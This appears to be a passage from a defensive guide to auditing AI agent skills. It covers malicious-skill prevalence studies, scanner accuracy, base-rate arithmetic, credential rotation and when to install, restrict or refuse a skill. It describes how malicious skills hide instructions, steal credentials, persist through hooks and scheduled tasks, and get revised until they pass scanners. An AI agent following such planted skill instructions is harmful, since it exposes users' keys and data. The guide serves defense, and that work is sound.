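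How much an allowlist disrupts everyday work depends on what the agent does. An agent that only processes invoices can manage with a handful of allowed addresses, but the user of an agent that researches products on the open web would constantly run into blocked pages or soon allow everything. Most allowlists apply to a whole machine or session and can't be set for one skill, so running the two kinds of work in separate environments solves much of this problem.

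Organisations can also restrict where skills come from. The Hacker News advises sending all new skills through a single source that the organisation controls. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that, since November 2026, GitHub has let administrators require Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers to come through plugins. Restricting sources gives reviewers one place to check, but it stops employees from trying out skills on their own. It also doesn't verify a pin, so organisations still need to compare the installed files with the approved ones.

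#### Removal and credential rotation

If a skill turns bad after installation, someone has to remove it from every machine, because the registry can't. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still had to remove installed skills by hand after Vercel and Microsoft took down the Paperclip copies. Zenity adds that copies may survive in other repositories and on sites that collect skills.

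Deleting a skill's folder may not remove everything the skill set up. Unit 42 found ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters and created a scheduled task, which kept contacting the attackers after the user had removed the skill. Trent describes malware that adds hooks to Claude Code's settings or tasks to VS Code's, which remain after the user removes the package that added them. The user should therefore look for new scheduled tasks, hooks, editor tasks and entries in the agent's memory. If malicious code has run, it's safer to reinstall the machine from a clean copy than to search for everything the code may have left.

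The next step is to rotate credentials, cancelling every password and key the skill could have reached and creating new ones. Zenity advises this whenever a user can't rule out that the malicious code ran. Records of outbound connections can help show whether it did, since a request to the attacker's server is strong evidence that the code ran. Finding no such request is reassuring only if the records cover the whole period.

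Users should rotate credentials on a different, clean machine, because malware on the old one could steal the new keys too. Rotation can take hours, and services that still use an old key will stop working until someone replaces it. The process is quicker if, before installation, the auditor listed the credentials the agent could reach. If the agent had access to only one limited key, the user has just that key to replace, but a developer's laptop may hold dozens. Replacing keys doesn't recover stolen data, so a company that used the altered postmark-mcp would also have to work out which emails the package had copied and whom to inform.

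## How often audits are right, and what to decide from them

How much an auditor should trust the result of an audit depends on how often the checks are wrong and how common malicious skills are where the user found the skill. The same warning is more likely to be right in a registry where one skill in five is malicious than in one where only one in a thousand is.

### How many public skills are malicious

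Published estimates range from under 0.2% to 26%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

The 26% comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They collected skills from the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025 and scanned 31,132 of them. The scanner found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of these, counting malicious code, careless code and patterns that could merely make harm easier. The researchers acknowledge that their scanner couldn't tell these apart. They also found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of the skills and thought these strongly suggested malicious intent, but they assigned severity from a fixed list of patterns and didn't check what each skill's author had meant to do.

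In January 2026, an overlapping team returned to the same two registries and did check whether suspicious skills were malicious. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 98,380 skills. A pattern search, helped by a language model, picked out 4,287 suspicious ones. The researchers ran these in containers with fake credentials, and 762 did something that needed explaining. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original total. One publisher had made 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand. Without that publisher, the share would be 0.07%.

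The 0.16% is a minimum, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed, they judged that 93.2% contained triggers the runs hadn't set off. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If all such skills were malicious, the share would be about 4%. That is probably too high, since nobody saw the dormant skills do harm, but it shows how uncertain an estimate from one crawl is.

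Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), who work for the security-scanning vendor Snyk, reported on 3,984 skills in February in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. Their scanner flagged a critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%), and they confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious before running out of time to review the rest. Their report distinguishes malicious skills from vulnerable ones, but Snyk (2026) announced the study under a headline about "1467 Malicious Payloads". That figure is the number of skills with any security issue, which could be as mild as access to a payment account.

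Two larger counts followed. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that a scanner combining fixed rules with a language model flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and that the researchers confirmed 400 of those by hand. The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills between March and May and found 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious.

| Source | Where and when | Flagged, suspicious or vulnerable | Malicious |
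|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Two registries, December 2025 | 26.1% | Not checked |
| Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | The same two, January 2026 | 4.4% | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub, February 2026 | 13.4% | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, published March 2026 | 0.4% | 0.27% |
| ESET | Popular repositories, March to May 2026 | 2.8% | 0.33% |

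The last column varies much less than the one before it, and the remaining variation is partly due to differences between registries. ClawHub has had higher confirmed shares than the wider collections. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found roughly 1% on ClawHub in April.

Dates matter too, because attackers upload in bursts. *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that malicious skills rose fivefold between March and May. The percentage of malicious skills also depends on the registry total used. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco figure that the ClawHavoc campaign planted over 800 skills, about 20% of ClawHub. Koi's similar count in February came to under 8% because it used a larger registry total.

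Some counts come without a total, so they can't be turned into rates. JFrog (2026), another security vendor, identified 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh after removing many false positives. The newest count, from 26 November, covers one campaign. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the firm AIR found 487 public repositories still carrying that campaign's malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories.

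A user's risk also differs from the share of malicious skills, because people don't choose skills at random. A few popular malicious skills, such as the altered Paperclip ones, can reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones. The calculations below assume that 5% of skills are malicious. That is well above the confirmed counts since March, but it allows for undetected malicious skills.

### How well the checks detect them

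Truong-Le and colleagues made the scanner comparison that is most useful to an auditor. They split a collection of 700 skills into 560 for tuning their methods and 140 for testing. They ran three existing scanners, one of them in two versions, and their own pipeline, in which language models judge a skill from up to three kinds of evidence: its contents, static findings and records of a test run.

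| Check | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Pipeline: contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Pipeline: contents and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Pipeline: contents and test run | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
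| Pipeline: all three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

If P is the share of flags that are right and R the share of malicious skills caught, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Of the full pipeline's 73 flags, 68 were correct, a precision of 0.93. It caught 68 of the 80 cases it should have flagged, a recall of 0.85. Its F1 score is 0.89.

Cisco's default scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills but flagged more than half of the benign ones. With a language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more benign ones. The researchers gave the scanner a model with 8 billion parameters, while their own pipeline used one with 122 billion for planning and the final verdict. The drop from 40 false alarms to five therefore doesn't show that the pipeline is better designed.

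The last four rows are a fairer comparison because the same models judged every case. Test-run records raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85, mostly by removing false alarms. When the models had only static findings and the skill's contents, they flagged so few skills that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. Adding static findings to the test-run records, however, helped them catch five more malicious skills with no new false alarms. Lan and Xiao's Runtime Skill Audit reached similar rates on other skills, which further supports running a skill as well as reading it.

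The number of alerts was a poor indicator of whether a skill was malicious. The YARA rules, which search files for known patterns, raised an average of 106 alerts on each benign skill and 60 on each malicious one. An auditor who started with the skills that had the most alerts would have reviewed benign ones first.

The full pipeline needs a lot of computing power. The researchers ran its models on eight data-centre GPUs, and the judging stage took a median of 109 seconds per skill, on top of a test run of up to five minutes. A company may also be unwilling to send private code to an outside model.

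Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite for that situation, using models small enough to run on local hardware. Conventional analysers first search the whole package so that the model doesn't have to. They look for actions such as reading secrets, contacting other machines or bypassing the user's approval. A small model reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities that the stated purpose would require. SkillLite then shows the model each finding with the lines it came from, and the model decides whether the purpose explains it.

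On three test sets, SkillLite reached F1 scores of 0.905, 0.966 and 0.807, taking 19 to 29 seconds per skill. The lowest score is probably the most relevant to an auditor, because the malicious skills in that set came from real registries, and Liu and colleagues had confirmed they were malicious by running them. In all 15 combinations of five small models and three test sets, SkillLite did better than asking the model directly for a verdict without the preparation, by up to 73.6 percentage points. SkillLite only reads skills, so it can't detect behaviour that appears only at run time.

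### What a flag or a clean verdict is worth

None of these figures directly gives the chance that a flagged skill is malicious. That also depends on the base rate, the share r of skills that are malicious to begin with. If a check has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is:

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

The chance that a skill is malicious despite a clean verdict is:

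r(1 − t) / (r(1 − t) + (1 − r)(1 − f))

It's easier to see with whole skills. Suppose a registry has 10,000, of which 500 (5%) are malicious, and the two checks perform as they did in the test:

| | Full pipeline | Cisco Skill Scanner, default |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 425 | 456 |
| Benign skills flagged | 792 | 5,225 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 35% | 8% |
| Malicious skills passed | 75 | 44 |
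| Benign skills passed | 8,708 | 4,275 |
| Chance that a passed skill is malicious | 0.9% | 1.0% |

A flag from Cisco's scanner raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 5% to only 8%. Its clean verdict is almost as informative as the pipeline's, but it clears only 43% of skills, compared with 88% for the pipeline, so the auditor has to examine the rest some other way.

The results change a great deal with the base rate:

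| Share of skills that are malicious | Pipeline's flag is right | Cisco's flag is right | Risk after the pipeline's clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 35% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 72% | 29% | 3.9% |

Field results fit this pattern. In their crawl of two registries, Liu and colleagues calculated that at most 1.1% of the flags from Cisco's scanner could have been right, even if it had caught every malicious skill they confirmed. In November, a small firm called Workloft ran NVIDIA's scanner, without its optional language model, over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a reading of all 276 high or critical findings. None pointed to anything malicious, and 269 were false. Some flagged skills quoted a typical malicious instruction to tell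 the agent to ignore it.

Most false alarms occur because benign skills do many of the same things as malicious ones. ESET's analysis of agent platforms found that 33% of skills communicate over the internet without any checks and 23% run commands, but fewer than 1% send collected data to an outside destination. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* defines "suspicious" behaviour as behaviour that could be malicious or benign depending on context the scanner doesn't have. The auditor usually has that context, so the right response to a flag is to read the lines that caused it. The scanner in *SkillScreen* (2026) likewise sends skills with high scores to a human reviewer.

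### What the test sets do to these figures

The 35% is uncertain because the test included only 60 benign skills. The pipeline's true false positive rate could plausibly be between 4% and 18%. At a base rate of 5%, that range alone would put the chance that a flag is right between about 20% and 55%.

Truong-Le and colleagues took two thirds of their benign skills from a public list without checking them for malice, so some of the "false alarms" could be correct. Researchers had either already caught the malicious skills or generated them, so the test leaves out the skills best at avoiding detection. The detection rate in a registry is probably lower than 85%.

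A detector can also learn to recognise which collection a skill came from instead of whether it is malicious. In this test, one source supplied only malicious skills and another only benign ones, so a detector could tell them apart by each source's formatting. The researchers kept identical copies from appearing in both the tuning set and the test set, but near copies, which attackers often publish by the dozen, could still appear in both.

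*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a larger test collection, can be used to measure this effect. *SkillScreen* explains that researchers can keep each family of similar malicious skills on one side of the training-test split, or hold back whole sources for the test. Holding back whole sources is closer to what an auditor faces, since the next malicious skill will come from a source the detector hasn't seen.

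Good results on several test sets aren't fully independent, because the sets share material. Half of the malicious skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' collection came from Guo and colleagues' MalSkillBench. SkillLite's developers also tested on MalSkillBench, and *MaliciousSkillBench* includes 3,944 malicious records from it.

### Curated collections or scanners

In June 2026, Trail of Bits got plainly malicious skills past several public scanners. It advises organisations not to rely on a scanner to decide which skills to trust, but to keep a curated collection, control who can add or update skills, pin versions and treat skills from public registries as untrusted code.

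Its strongest argument is that attackers can revise a skill until it passes. The calculation above assumes that the pipeline catches 85% of malicious skills, but the pipeline would catch none of the skills revised this way. If every attacker in a registry did this, a skill that passed would have a 5.4% chance of being malicious, slightly more than before the scan, because the pipeline would have removed only benign skills.

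Trail of Bits also found that legitimate skills can look alarming. Anthropic's official skills for office documents include a script that loads extra code into another program to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. In a skill from an unknown author, that would be a serious warning sign. Knowing who wrote a skill helps an auditor judge whether it is malicious when the code alone doesn't settle it.

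Registries that scan skills still carry malicious ones. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries with security checks, including ClawHub and skills.sh. According to ThreatRoundup, one malicious skill from the November campaign was still on skills.sh with three passed audits next to its name. Users who see three passes may check a skill less carefully than if they saw none.

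One reason to scan skills is that there are far too many for people to read. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, put the number on skills.sh at more than a million. They want registries to hold back any skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. Snyk has a commercial interest in this advice, but the researchers don't ask anyone to trust a clean verdict, and they tell users to review skills by hand as well.

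Many attackers also make little effort to hide. The publisher of the 85 brand imitations put the same 26 lines in every one, and a search for two common patterns together would have found 83 of them. Workloft's scan took about 3.5 seconds per skill and blocked nine of the ten malicious skills the firm had planted, though the firm had also written them. A check that quick is worth running even if a skilled attacker can get past it.

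Supporters of scanning can reasonably reply to the advice about curation that whoever chooses the skills can make mistakes, as the maintainers who accepted AIR's landing-page skill did. No one seems to have measured how many skills in curated collections are malicious. Snyk's scanner raised no critical findings in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 4%. Snyk's researchers also warn that attackers can inflate download counts.

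The two sides mostly disagree about what to trust, and less about what to do. Choosing a good source lowers the base rate of malicious skills before the audit starts, and a scan then removes some of those that remain. If choosing better sources cut the malicious share from 5% to 0.3%, it would reduce a company's risk more than the pipeline's clean verdict does, and the company could still run the pipeline afterwards. A scanner can give an auditor a reason to reject a skill or reread part of it, but Trail of Bits is right that a clean verdict shouldn't be enough to approve an installation.

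### Choosing between four outcomes

An audit lowers the chance of installing a malicious skill, and restrictions lower the damage if one is installed. The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the damage, so an auditor can work on whichever is easier to reduce.

Suppose a thief with the user's accounting password could cause a loss of €20,000. If the remaining risk is 0.9%, the expected loss is €180, which is too much for a skill that saves an hour. A second scanner might halve the risk if it makes different mistakes from the first. But if the user keeps the password off the machine and the worst loss falls to €500, the expected loss is less than €5. These amounts are invented, but restricting what a skill can access will often reduce the expected loss more than another scan would, and it also limits the damage from an attack that every scanner missed.

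The auditor can reach a decision by answering these questions in order:

1. Did the audit find something harmful with no innocent explanation, such as hidden instructions or a stolen canary credential? If so, refuse the skill.
2. Will anything run that nobody can read or explain? If the publisher can't clear it up, refuse the skill, or write a replacement if the task is small.
3. Could the skill reach data, money or accounts that the user can't afford to lose, or does it depend on a source that can change later? If so, install it with restrictions.
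4. If the answer to all three is no, install it, pinned to the audited version.

A scanner's flag isn't enough to refuse a skill at the first question, but what the auditor finds in the flagged lines may be. A skill also shouldn't pass just because it does what its documentation describes. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 115 did something undocumented, so comparing declared with actual behaviour could have exposed them. For the other 42, a reader could have inferred all of the behaviour from the public description, so the auditor has to ask whether the user would want that behaviour at all.

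After refusing a malicious skill, the auditor should report it to the registry. Registries eventually removed or delisted all 157 of those skills. But removal can be slow. Eight of the 76 skills that Snyk's researchers had confirmed as malicious were still available when Snyk published its findings.

An agent can write a short script in minutes, so writing a replacement for a third-party skill is now realistic. Describing the task from scratch, in a session where the third-party skill isn't installed, reduces the risk that its instructions will influence the new version. The user still has to test the result and check any packages it imports. The replacement may also contain mistakes that the original's author already fixed, so this approach works best for small tasks with results that are easy to verify.

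Restrictions suit skills that seem honest but handle something valuable. The main ones are running the skill on a separate machine or in a container, giving it copies of only the files it needs, limiting its outbound connections to an allowlist, and giving it limited credentials that the user can revoke. If the skill can't do its job under restrictions the user can accept, the auditor should go back to the first two outcomes.

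### The decision on the invoice skill

If Cisco's default scanner had flagged the invoice skill at the start because its script reads files and contacts an outside address, the chance of malice would have risen from the base rate of 5% to 8%. Refusing the skill on that evidence would usually have been a mistake. But in the decoy test, the script sent the canary key from `accounts.json` to the exchange-rate service, so the auditor refuses the skill no matter how many scans come back clean.

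The case would be harder if the script had opened `accounts.json` but used only the suppliers' names, and the request to `stats.example.net` had been the PDF package's ordinary usage report. The auditor would then have four mismatches or excesses: an undeclared file, an undeclared connection, an undeclared package and permission to run any `python3` command. All four would have plausible explanations. The whole script is readable, so the skill passes the second question once somebody has also examined the helper package that receives the settings file.

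It doesn't get past the third. Invoices contain bank details, and the exchange rates come from a service that the user doesn't control. A freelancer with a few invoices a month could reasonably install the skill with these restrictions:

- Put copies of the invoices in a folder that contains nothing else.
- Narrow the `allowed-tools` line to the one script, or delete it.
- Allow connections only to `rates.example.com` and the agent's model provider, which also blocks the usage report.
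- Turn off automatic updates and check the file hashes before each session.

The script could then leak the invoices only to those two destinations, and the folder would contain no accounting key for it to take.

A company that processes thousands of invoices should probably write its own version. The script is about 80 lines long, and a programmer could replace it in a day or so. The programmer could take the rates from a central bank and compare the new script's totals with figures the accounts department has already checked. The company would then not have to audit an outside publisher's updates.
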